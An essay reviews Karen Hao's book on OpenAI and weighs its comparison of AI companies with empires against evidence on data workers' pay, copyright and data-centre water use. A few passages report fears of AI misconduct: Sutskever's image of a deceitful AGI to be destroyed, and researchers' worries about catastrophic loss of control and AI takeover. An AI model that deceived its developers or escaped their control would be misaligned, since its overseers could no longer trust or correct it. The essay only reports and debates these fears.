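# Karen Hao's argument in "Empire of AI" that AI companies behave like empires

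## What the book argues

*Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI* is a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao. It tells the history of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and reports on the people and places that supply the text, images, cheap labour, land, electricity and water such products need. Hao argues that OpenAI and its rivals behave like the colonial empires of Europe in that they take resources they do not own, exploit labour, control knowledge and justify all this with a moral mission.

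Hao studied mechanical engineering at MIT and worked in the technology industry before she became a journalist. She has covered AI since 2018 and OpenAI since 2019, for MIT Technology Review, The Wall Street Journal and The Atlantic. The book draws on about 300 interviews with around 260 people, according to Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*. More than 90 were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, and about 40 more came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Hao also used company memos and Slack messages, but OpenAI did not cooperate with her. About half of her interviewees came from inside the companies, which affects the book's focus. Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, found the imperial argument compelling but noted that it often slips into the background while Hao returns to intrigue in the San Francisco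 offices. Her argument that AI companies behave like empires rests mostly on the other half of her reporting, from countries such as Kenya, Colombia, Chile and Uruguay.

The book became a New York Times bestseller and won the National Book Critics Circle's nonfiction award for 2025. Kirkus Reviews reported that the committee's chair called it a "gripping tale in which there are no heroes, not even tragic ones."

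OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. Hao told Democracy Now!, in *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), that Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and now its chief executive, chose the nonprofit form to attract researchers because he could not compete with Google on money. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft, whose investment later reached $13 billion. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors but held only 26 percent of the shares after the change, slightly less than Microsoft, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Elon Musk, another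 co-founder, sued over the move away from the nonprofit form, and a jury rejected his suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. When Hao finished writing in January 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion. By December 2026 it was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

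### The features of an empire

In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, taken from the book's prologue, Hao calls empire the only metaphor she has found that captures what AI companies are. She told The Intercept (2026) that the book focuses on four parallels between these companies and empires.

Hao argues that AI companies, like empires, lay claim to resources that belong to others. Her example is a private photo album that someone put on Flickr, an image-hosting site, without imagining that a company would use it to train an image generator. She also includes the work of artists and writers, and the land, energy and water that data centres use, such as the drinking water Google sought for a site near Santiago, Chile. She considers this imperial because the companies behave as if these things were already theirs and then set the rules for acquiring more.

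Empires also grow rich on labour that they pay for badly or not at all. AI companies depend on data workers, who label, rate or filter training material. Hao's best-known example is a Kenyan man who sorted violent and sexual text for OpenAI at about two dollars an hour. Her argument about labour also covers people whose jobs the models may take. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Hao reads this as a plan to replace labour. Evidence about wages in Nairobi is relevant only to her claim about data workers.

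Another feature is the control of knowledge, discussed below. The last is the civilising mission. European empires claimed to bring progress to the peoples they ruled, and each claimed to be better than its rivals. Hao sees the same claim of progress in Altman's blog post of September 2024, which promised "massive prosperity" and, in time, a repaired climate, a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. The rivalry matters as much to her argument as the promise. She says Google was cast as the evil empire in OpenAI's early years, and Silicon Valley now casts China in that role. In an interview recorded in Kuo's *Why AI Companies Are 'Modern-Day Empires'*, Hao counts this rivalry as a fifth feature. The count makes little difference, since the rivalry serves to justify the other features either way.

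Hao acknowledges one large difference, that AI companies do not practise the overt violence of colonial rule. She is less consistent about how literally to take the word "empire". In the prologue she uses it as a metaphor, but in the interview with Kuo she says that the companies "check off all the features of empires", which sounds more like a classification, and a classification has to be accurate as well as illuminating.

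### Control of knowledge

Hao argues that AI companies decide much of what anyone can find out about AI. In her account, they hire most of the leading researchers and fund many of the others. Managers influence which questions their researchers get the time and computers to pursue, and legal and communications departments review the results before publication. Hao told Bianet that companies also dismiss people who leak or talk to the press, partly as a warning to everyone else. Younger scientists, she argues, see all this and choose topics that will get them hired.

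The hiring is the best-documented part. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), found that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, against 21 percent in 2004. A salary does not dictate a conclusion, of course. It does help to decide which subjects get studied, and so does access to computers. Hao has a telling example from the Chinese company Baidu. When Baidu hurried to build its own version of ChatGPT, employees who were using AI to look for new drugs had to suspend their research and give up their chips to the chatbot. Nobody censored them. Their work simply lost out to a more urgent commercial project, and I think it is fair to

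 say that crowding out of this kind probably shapes the field more than any forbidden paper does.

Hao spent three days at OpenAI in 2019, and her 2020 profile described a company that preached transparency but worked in secret. The release of GPT-4 in 2023 supported her account, because OpenAI withheld the model's size and details of its training data and hardware. Hao can therefore write only that GPT-4 was "reportedly" more than fifteen thousand times larger than the first GPT model of 2018. The same lack of disclosure hinders outsiders who want to check claims about such a model's energy use or whose writing it was trained on.

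Hao's main example of outright suppression is the case of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. In 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models, the kind of system that underlies ChatGPT. They warned that such models use a great deal of energy, absorb racist and sexist language from their training text, and write so fluently that readers trust them too much. Gebru gave The Markup an example from the paper, in which a Palestinian man was arrested after he posted "good morning" and Facebook's software translated it as "attack them". The translation was so fluent that it showed no sign of being wrong.

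*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) opens in late November 2020, when a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, summoned Gebru to a last-minute video meeting. Google wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names removed from it. Gebru set conditions and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google said it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru has always maintained that the company fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper fell below the company's standard and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru and worked on the paper.

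Even on Google's account, the company used its power as an employer against research that criticised a technology its search engine already relied on. That is good evidence for part of Hao's argument, but it does not support her statement to The Intercept that "any research that reveals inconvenient truths is actively censored." The paper was published in March 2021, and the dispute made it one of the best known in the field. The industry as a whole may dominate AI research, but it is harder to say that of any one company, because Google, OpenAI and Meta compete for the same researchers and none of them employs most of the field. By the time of the book, however, Hao was calling individual companies empires.

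Hao extends her point about knowledge beyond laboratories to languages. In a passage on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page, she argues that large language models speed up the loss of languages. Only a few languages have enough text online to train such models well. As the models become part of everyday infrastructure, speakers of other languages have more reason to switch to English or another dominant language. The mechanism behind this prediction is plausible, and the prediction would hold even if every company published everything.

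### From "AI Colonialism" to the book

The thesis is older than ChatGPT. Hao (2022) traced it to scholarship she had discovered two years earlier, which argued that AI was creating a new colonial order. The idea led to her four-part series "AI Colonialism", published in April 2022. The Pulitzer Center (2022), which supported the work, names Heidi Swart, Nadine Freischlad and Andrea Paola Hernández as her reporting partners. The series covered surveillance in South Africa, data labelling during Venezuela's economic collapse, ride-hailing drivers in Indonesia who organised against the algorithms that managed them, and a Māori couple in New Zealand using AI to revive their language.

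Hao's introduction to the MIT Technology Review series, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), hardly mentions OpenAI and is more guarded than the book. Hao wrote there that the AI industry "does not seek to capture land" as the conquistadors did. Three years later she included land in her list of seized resources, and she told Bianet that the companies "literally grab a lot of land" for data centres. A construction boom in the meantime had given the comparison a physical side that it had lacked. Still, buying or leasing a site differs from conquering one, and Hao marked that difference more carefully in 2022.

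Hao draws openly on earlier writers. In the introduction she names *The Costs of Connection* (2019), by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, as a founding text on "data colonialism". Couldry and Mejias argue that companies appropriate human life in the form of data much as colonisers appropriated land, and that this continues the function of colonialism without its characteristic violence. Hao makes the same distinction. She also took up the phrase "decolonial AI", the title of a 2020 paper by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac. They described how developers test systems on populations with weak legal protection and rely on badly paid, unseen workers, and they asked what AI would look like if the people affected helped make it. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which is some evidence against the idea that companies suppress all research that is awkward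 for them. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) traced AI back to lithium mines, warehouses and scraped photographs, and treated it as an extractive industry. Hao covers much of the same material on labour and resources. She adds to this earlier work an account of who made the decisions inside OpenAI and what they believed when they made them.

Hao set out to write about the parallels between AI and colonialism, she told The Intercept, and turned to OpenAI because so much of what the public now thinks of as AI began with choices made there. That changed her thesis. She told Hendrix that she had originally called the whole AI industry an empire, but the book treats each company as its own empire, because empires justify themselves by claiming to be better than their rivals. Britain claimed to be better than the Dutch, France claimed to be better than Britain, and each used the claim to defend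 its conquests. On her account, DeepMind had talked about AGI before OpenAI existed, but OpenAI turned the pursuit into a race. It presented itself as the good alternative to Google and then tried to win by scaling, which means improving models with more data, more computing power and larger networks. Treating companies separately also lets Hao hold particular people responsible for particular decisions, which is difficult to do with a whole industry.

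### Three claims

Hao's comparison of AI companies to empires combines claims that could be true or false independently. One claim, about extraction, is that the companies take data, labour and natural resources from people who have little power to refuse, and give them little in return. Whether this is true depends on wages, consent and water use, and the answer could differ from place to place.

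Hao also argues that the promise of AGI, together with warnings of its dangers, makes the companies' power seem justified. In the prologue she calls AGI "largely rhetorical" and an excuse for seeking more wealth and power. But she told Bianet that she had begun the book expecting to find mostly marketing and had instead met people with deep convictions, both the "boomers" who expect abundance from AGI and the "doomers" who expect catastrophe. A sincere or true belief can still legitimise a company's power, so showing that the AGI mission is useful to OpenAI does not settle whether AGI is possible or dangerous.

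Finally, Hao argues that nothing about today's AI was inevitable, and that much of what societies need from it, in health care or education for instance, calls for far smaller models. Her example to follow is the Māori language project, whose founders asked their community whether it wanted the technology before they built it, obtained consent for the recordings and restricted the use of the data by licence. The review in Science News, *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?*, welcomed the example but called her roadmap "a little rudimentary". Much of her argument depends on there having been an alternative, because she accuses the companies of imposing harms when they could have chosen otherwise. If scaling was the only way to get the benefits that people now want from AI, the dispute is largely about fair pay, consent and compensation.

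## The evidence on labour, data and water

### Okinyi and the ChatGPT filter

In November 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, an American outsourcing company that employed data labellers in Nairobi. OpenAI wanted a filter to stop its models from describing child abuse or explaining methods of suicide, and such a filter learns from examples that people have labelled. About 50 Kenyans did the labelling, at first without knowing who the client was. One of them was Mophat Okinyi, Hao's best-known example. She told his story before the book came out, in the Wall Street Journal podcast episode *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023). Okinyi worked on the sexual content team, where he read and labelled descriptions of incest, rape and sex with animals, many of them involving children. The passages grew from a sentence or two to five or six paragraphs.

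The book gives his quota as 15,000 items a month, according to Bishop's *AI will kill us/save us*. That is about 700 each working day, or one every 40 seconds over an eight-hour shift. Sama workers told TIME they read 150 to 250 passages a day, according to Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT's AI content filters devastated workers' mental health*. The texts grew longer, which may explain some of the gap. The quota is therefore a poor guide to the whole team's daily workload, though even the lower number means hours of such reading.

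The accounts of pay differ less. The Wall Street Journal reported that the team earned $1.50 to $3.75 an hour, and TIME, which had payslips, found take-home pay of $1.32 to $2. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, so a worker on $2 received 16 percent of the price. OpenAI said it had not known that the workers' share was so small. Sama replied that the fee also covered costs such as infrastructure, and that it set wages by a recognised formula for a living wage. Neither company's reply contradicts Hao's figures. OpenAI's reply helps her argument, because it suggests that a company can buy labour through a contractor without finding out what the workers earn.

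Okinyi said the work made him withdraw from his wife and from the stepdaughter he adored, because seeing the girl reminded him of what he had read. One evening he came home with the fish his wife had asked for and found that she and the girl had moved out. Sama provided counselling, but he said the counsellors asked him little more than how his day had been. The company said its leaders had been unaware of the psychological effects. Okinyi's wife declined to comment, and his account alone cannot prove that the job ended his marriage. But a colleague who labelled violent texts described nightmares and a fear of other people, and it is very likely that months of this reading harmed at least some workers.

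Sama cancelled the one-year contract after five months because of a dispute with OpenAI over a related project, and later stopped doing content moderation. Okinyi told Hao that he was proud to have helped make ChatGPT safe but wondered whether he had received enough in return. He helped start a union for workers like himself and later founded Techworker Community Africa, according to Sundance Collab's *Mophat Okinyi*.

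### Fuentes and the argument from local wages

Hao's other main witness on labour, Oskarina Fuentes, worked from home for Appen, an Australian data-labelling platform. She signed up while studying to be an oil and gas engineer in Venezuela. When hyperinflation wiped out the value of the job she had been promised, she moved to Colombia, where she already held citizenship. *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), by Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández in MIT Technology Review, describes her life there. Fuentes tagged images and sorted products, usually for cents apiece. In good times she averaged $70 a week. Later she made only $6 or $8 some weeks, too little to withdraw, though a rare lucrative task could pay $300 in a few hours. Because such tasks vanished within seconds, she kept an alarm on her computer through the night and took walks only at weekends. Appen once suspended her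 account for "dishonest answers". It admitted the mistake when she appealed, but she had to plead for months to get back in.

The companies' best defence is that these wages are low by Californian standards but not by local ones. Appen said it adjusts its rates to the minimum wage where each worker lives, and Fuentes earned about as much as she had at a Colombian call centre. In 2023, when Colombia's minimum wage was $209 a month, she was making $200 or $300, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023). Daily Maverick (2025) reported that the book puts the pay of OpenAI's moderators in Kenya slightly above the minimum wage. The gap between annotators' pay and local wages was much greater inside Venezuela, where an annotator quoted in Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) said that he could earn in one day what others earned in a month, which was then about $30.

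This defence is stronger than Hao's comparison with empires suggests. Fuentes said "I've survived because of this platform", and she was hoping for a better employer, not for the platform to leave. But comparing wages leaves out the unpaid hours she spent waiting for tasks. It also means judging the pay for reading about child rape all day against a minimum wage for ordinary work. And a worker who earns more than her neighbours may still be unable to bargain. Scale AI, whose clients included OpenAI, cut the pay of some North African workers by more than a third within months, and when they objected it threatened to ban anyone who engaged in "revolutions and protests". Scale said it had brought the rates into line with similar projects. Hernández tried Scale's platform from Venezuela and made 11 cents in two hours, although the company put the average there at a little over 90 cents an hour.

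The Colombian case supports a claim about the industry, which is what Hao was writing about in 2022, but it shows little about OpenAI in particular. Fuentes worked for Appen, which served clients such as Google and Facebook, and carmakers' race to build self-driving cars had caused much of the boom in labelling.

### Data workers since the book

Reporting from 2026 suggests that conditions in Kenya have not improved much. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) described workers who often earn a few dollars a day. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, annotated pornography for eight hours and then worked a second shift posing as an AI companion in sexual chats with strangers. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. At a meeting of the Data Labelers Association, of which he is secretary general, a speaker made a comparison similar to Hao's, likening the technology companies to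 the chartered company that once ran British East Africa.

Former moderators told AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) about months "on the bench", when an employer suspends them without pay but expects them to remain available. Software scored their speed and accuracy, and they could lose a bonus or a contract over a small drop. A man from Tigray in Ethiopia had to judge posts about the war in his own region as quickly as any others. AlgorithmWatch found its witnesses through direct outreach and a survey sent to encrypted chat groups, which is a good way to hear from people who fear their employer but cannot show how common such treatment is. CBS News heard a related complaint that Sama hurried workers through six-month contracts in three months and then left them without pay for the rest. Sama denied pushing them to work faster than its clients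 required.

Sama itself has collapsed. In April 2026 it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing its contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November it was selling its assets and blaming lawsuits, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Defenders of outsourcing can blame the litigation for the lost jobs. Hao's side can answer that workers have little leverage when a single distant client can end a thousand jobs. The Rest of World article *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* reported that Fuentes, at 35, was still on Appen, competing with thousands of others for tasks worth 5 to 25 cents, and now also faced being replaced by AI.

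### Data taken without asking

Hao told The Intercept, which was suing OpenAI over the use of its articles, that companies take their training data without credit or payment. The companies mostly do not deny that they used copyrighted work without asking. They argue that this is legal in the United States under fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

Courts have so far given copyright holders partial support. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on the use of books to train AI. William Alsup held that training Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but he warned that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court,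 the Third Circuit, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use remains open, as The Rio Times explained in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

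Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books, in a settlement that received final approval in July 2026. The payment was for downloading pirated copies, not for training on them, and the settlement sets no precedent about either. The case does show that a leading AI company took books from pirate sites and paid only after the authors sued. This fits Hao's description of companies that behave as if things already belonged to them, but it is evidence about Anthropic alone, not OpenAI.

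Even a complete victory for the companies would not refute Hao, because a ruling of fair use means that they did not legally need consent, not that anyone gave it. The person with the private Flickr album is also in a weaker position than a novelist, since the settlement covered only books and few people would go to court over holiday photographs.

### The Cerrillos figure

Hao's most dramatic number about water came from Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago, where Google wanted to build a data centre. Local activists read the company's 347-page environmental filing and found that the centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second. That is 5,329,584,000 litres a year. Hao divided this by 5,097,946, the figure she had for the residents' annual use, and wrote that the centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population.

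The second figure was in cubic metres, but the municipal water agency had labelled it as litres in its answer to a freedom of information request. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the residents used 5,097,946,720 litres in 2019, and the correct ratio is 1.045.

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the mistake. The original figure implied that each resident used about 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass, for drinking, cooking and washing. The corrected figure implies 159 litres, close to the Chilean average. The same chapter also describes a Google project in Uruguay that would have used as much water as 55,000 people. The Cerrillos centre would have drawn less than twice as much as the Uruguay project, so it could not have matched the water use of 88 million people.

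Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, found the error six months after publication. Masley (2025) guessed correctly that someone had confused the units. In the comments under his post, Hao explained that the number had also seemed strange to her before publication. Her Chilean collaborator had asked the agency whether it meant cubic metres and got no answer, and local journalists and organisations then vouched for the figure. Hao had been diligent in asking people but had not done the division herself. The agency eventually confirmed the mistake, and on 17 December 2025 Hao (2025) published a correction and took full responsibility. In the revised sentence, the centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

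Masley also objected that 169 litres a second was the most Google would be allowed to draw, not what it would normally use. Companies ask for enough to cover the hottest days with every server running. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission for about the same maximum and used only a fifth of it, 275 million gallons in a year. Masley estimated from this that the Chilean centre would use about 1 million gallons a day, which he calculated as 0.22 times the city's use and 3 percent of the water system that serves Cerrillos and its neighbours.

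His calculations are inconsistent. A million gallons a day is 1.38 billion litres a year, but his post gives 1.767 billion, and the 3 percent depends on that inflated total. The 0.22 seems to come from taking 3 percent of the 650,000 people on the system (19,500) and dividing by the population of Cerrillos. The direct calculation gives 0.27 instead of 0.22, and 2.6 percent instead of 3 percent.

| Assumed use | Litres a year | Compared with Cerrillos residents' use | Share of the water system |
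|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted maximum, 169 litres a second | 5.33 billion | 1.05 times | 9.8% |
| Masley's estimate, 1 million gallons a day | 1.38 billion | 0.27 times | 2.6% |
| Same volume as The Dalles | 1.04 billion | 0.20 times | 1.9% |

These slips hardly affect his case. His claim that Hao was wrong by a factor of 4,500 is less fair, because he reached it by multiplying her clear 1,000-fold error by an estimate based on one site in Oregon.

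Hao kept the maximum for two reasons. Scientists do not agree on how much to reduce such a figure for an unbuilt data centre, so any reduction would be speculation. Companies can also ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Aragon, Spain, where it sought 48 percent more for three existing data centres. These reasons justify the words "could use", but they do not justify leaving out that the figure is a maximum, as the corrected sentence still does.

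Masley's position in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation and is a major funder of AI safety work, connected the dispute to a larger one. The host at The Intercept introduced the objections as coming mainly from "supporters of artificial intelligence". WIRED reported that an industry coalition had shared one of his posts approvingly, and that he denies taking the industry's money. His allegiances may explain why he looked for errors, but they don't affect whether his unit conversion, 1,000 litres to a cubic metre, is correct. Hao called his criticisms "very valid", and Masley added a note to his post commending her for being direct and for correcting both major errors he had found.

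The data centre never used any water. Residents and the municipality had challenged its permit over water and air quality, according to Climate Case Chart. Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) reports that a court partially reversed the permit in February 2024 and told Google to take climate change into account. That September, Google said it would start the process from scratch and change the cooling system, which CBS News described as water-intensive. WIRED later reported that the company had halted the project, although more than a dozen other data centres have been built or are planned around Santiago.

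The project in Uruguay went much the same way. The environment ministry kept Google's water figures secret until a sociologist, Daniel Pena, sued and won in March 2023. The plan called for 2 million gallons of drinking water a day, during a drought so severe that much of Montevideo soon had salty tap water. Google then switched to waterless cooling and cut the size of the centre by two thirds. Masley puts the likely use at 0.3 percent of the local water system, and even the full 2 million gallons would have been only 1.5 percent. But Uruguayans could not debate the water use while the figures were secret, and Hao's objection to the secrecy does not depend on the amount.

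### Withdrawal and consumption

Hao's other correction concerns the water used by AI worldwide. The book stated that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, half of what the UK consumes. She took the range from "Making AI Less Thirsty", by Pengfei Li, Jianyi Yang, Mohammad Islam and Shaolei Ren. The paper gave that range (4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres) as its projection for withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source. Consumption is the part not returned to the source, and the paper projected that at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about a tenth as much.

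The difference is so large because the study included the water withdrawn by the power stations that supply the data centres, and these stations return most of it. Hao's original paragraph also emphasised drinking water just before giving the total, though Masley calculated that only about 3 percent of the total would be drinkable. The new version replaces "consume" with "use", describes the water as "predominantly fresh" and mentions electricity generation. It omits the lower figure, so readers still cannot tell that most of the water is returned. Hao pointed out to The Intercept that the returned water may be warmer or polluted. That is a fair reply to Masley's description of it as unaffected, but it does not make withdrawal the better measure of scarcity. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, told WIRED that he increasingly doubts whether the power stations' water belongs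 in the total, because hardly anyone counts it for other industries.

Global totals are a poor guide to harm because water shortages are local. The book's one case that involves OpenAI directly is in Iowa, where Microsoft's data centres used about 11.5 million gallons in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there. That was 6 percent of the district's water, or, by Masley's estimate, as much as about 70 acres of corn use at the height of the season. Both comparisons are accurate, and which one matters depends on how much water the district had to spare. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that water was not a nationwide crisis but that AI data centres would be "a big problem" in places already short of it.

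Of the three kinds of evidence, the evidence on labour most strongly supports Hao's claim about extraction. OpenAI and Sama accept the main facts about pay, and workers in several countries describe the same weak position, although nobody has measured how typical the worst cases are. Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies took the data, but whether they did so legally is contested. The evidence on water supports a narrower claim than Hao first made: Google asked two drought-stricken places for a great deal of drinking water, and in one of them the government hid the amount. Local people fought the plans in both places and Google changed them, so these are poor examples of people who could not refuse.

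## Whether the AGI mission and safety warnings serve to justify the companies

People who would object to low wages or secret water plans in another industry may put up with them from a company they expect to cure diseases or prevent a catastrophe. Hao tries to explain this tolerance with an argument about legitimation, meaning how power comes to seem justified, and her argument does not depend on anyone lying.

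### The steps of the argument

Hao begins with the definition of AGI. Scientists do not agree on what human intelligence is, so nobody can say for certain when a machine has matched it. A company can therefore describe the goal in whatever way suits its audience. She told Drilled that Altman presents AGI to Congress as a cure for cancer and climate change, to chief executives as a worker they can buy as a service, and to consumers as a friend or assistant.

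The meaning of OpenAI's mission has shifted in a similar way, as a passage quoted in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* illustrates. In 2015, benefiting humanity meant running a nonprofit that published its research. A year later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to his co-founders that it was "totally OK to not share the science". By 2019 the mission meant taking investors' money, in 2022 releasing ChatGPT as fast as possible, and in 2024 giving people AI tools free or cheaply.

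Boomers and doomers disagree about what AGI will do, but Hao stresses that both believe it is possible and coming soon. She told Democracy Now! that both groups therefore conclude they should control the technology themselves instead of democratising it. Fear of AGI supports this conclusion at least as well as hope for its benefits does. According to Hao, OpenAI spread the idea that publishing AI research could be dangerous, which gave other companies a respectable reason to keep their own work secret.

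In Hao's account, the companies also justify themselves by pointing to a rival, first Google and later China. In a prologue passage on the Whiting Foundation's page, she sums up the reasoning of the European empires as "In an arms race, all bets are off". If the winner takes everything and the rival is worse, slowing down seems irresponsible, even for the sake of safety. *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI* (Bellan, 2025) quotes Hao describing the result as "speed over efficiency, speed over safety, speed over exploratory research".

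A sufficiently large promise can make almost any present harm to a Kenyan data worker or a Chilean suburb look acceptable, even if the promise has only a small chance of coming true. Because AGI has no fixed definition, there is no date by which the companies will clearly have failed to build it. Speaking to Drilled, Hao asked how long people are supposed to wait.

### The conflicts inside OpenAI

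Hao's evidence for these beliefs comes mostly from inside OpenAI. In the book's account, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy at a company retreat. He told his colleagues that it represented an AGI they had built and thought was good but then found to be deceitful, and that OpenAI's duty was to destroy it. In 2023 he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," as Fortune (2025) reported from an excerpt. These scenes don't look much like marketing, since he was speaking to his own colleagues. But he was still planning to release AGI even though he thought his staff would need a bunker.

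The founding of Anthropic is better evidence for Hao. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other senior employees left OpenAI after disagreements about safety and the commercial release of GPT-3, an earlier language model. They founded Anthropic, which also trains ever larger models and sells access to them. Anthropic argues that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. OpenAI had made much the same argument about Google. Hao does not accept Anthropic as the good alternative, and Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao* lists it among her empires.

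Warnings about AI have attracted founders before. Before co-founding OpenAI, the young Greg Brockman avidly read Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for about two decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Transformer's *Book Review* calls such warnings "intoxicating". Telling ambitious people that a technology could decide humanity's fate may make them want to build it.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, then took him back within days. Hao told Democracy Now! that boomers and doomers had been fighting over how quickly to build and release the technology, and that each side had thought Altman was one of its own. The board leaned towards the doomers and lost trust in him. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired him, gave a simpler reason, saying they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). She said Altman lied to other directors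 to get her off the board after she co-published a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's.

A board might dismiss the head of any company for dishonesty, so Toner's account weakens a purely ideological reading of Altman's firing. It does not rule one out, because dishonesty is more alarming in someone who may soon control the most powerful technology in the world. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Sutskever had told three directors that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI".

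Money had much to do with Altman's return. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that depended on him, some had already committed the money to buying a house, and Microsoft and other investors feared for their stakes. This supports Hao's view that the mission gives way when it conflicts with money. But the firing shows that the people most worried about safety were more than a source of good publicity, because they used the nonprofit's legal power to remove the man who was raising the money.

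Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, both left in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had not given their team all the computing power it had promised. This could mean that OpenAI valued a reputation for safety more than the research itself, or that it had promised the same scarce chips to too many teams.

### The safety researchers' reply

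AI safety researchers have mostly replied to the older, general charge that talk of extinction serves the industry, not to Hao's book itself. Masley answered her directly, but he wrote about water. Tufte (2026) reviewed the book in *Empires of AI* as a reader interested in AI safety. He changed his mind about several things at OpenAI but had doubts about the comparison with empires.

The dispute mixes the questions of whether the belief in dangerous AGI is sincere, how it benefits the companies, and whether it is correct. A surgeon paid per operation may sincerely recommend one, profit from it, and be right that the patient needs it.

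There is strong evidence that the safety warnings are sincere. Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that Yudkowsky was publishing papers on the subject by 2008, when there was hardly an industry to promote. Goedecke makes this point even though he finds the idea of an AI apocalypse too silly to believe. Some believers have also made sacrifices for their views. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was willing to lose $2 million to be free to criticise the company, according to The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030.

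Hao accepts most of this. She told Drilled that the gap between what executives say and what they believe "collapses over time", and that she had met employees who joined for the salary and later became complete believers. This plausibly explains why people whose income depends on the belief come to hold it, but not why others held it before the companies existed or resigned because of it.

Goedecke's defence of the believers helps Hao's argument, because sincere beliefs can still be useful to a company. He explains that many of them think someone will build superintelligence regardless, and that the first system could stop all the others. Someone who trusts their own intentions may then feel obliged to build it first, which is the rival-empire argument held in good faith. Goedecke adds that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had just joined OpenAI, citing a risk of "catastrophic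 and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

It is less clear how much the companies need the warnings. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, but Meta still expected to spend up to $72 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Bellan. A company with a promise of abundance, a rival and a profitable business can evidently expand on this scale without warning of extinction. Hao's argument is therefore more convincing about the boomers' promises than about the doomers' fears.

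She is also wrong to say that doomers in general want to control AGI themselves. That describes Anthropic's founders well enough. But Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a warning that applies to good empires as much as bad ones. Shapira reported in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, publicly attacks safety researchers who join those companies. A halt to frontier training would cost the companies far more than most of the labour or copyright rules their other critics want.

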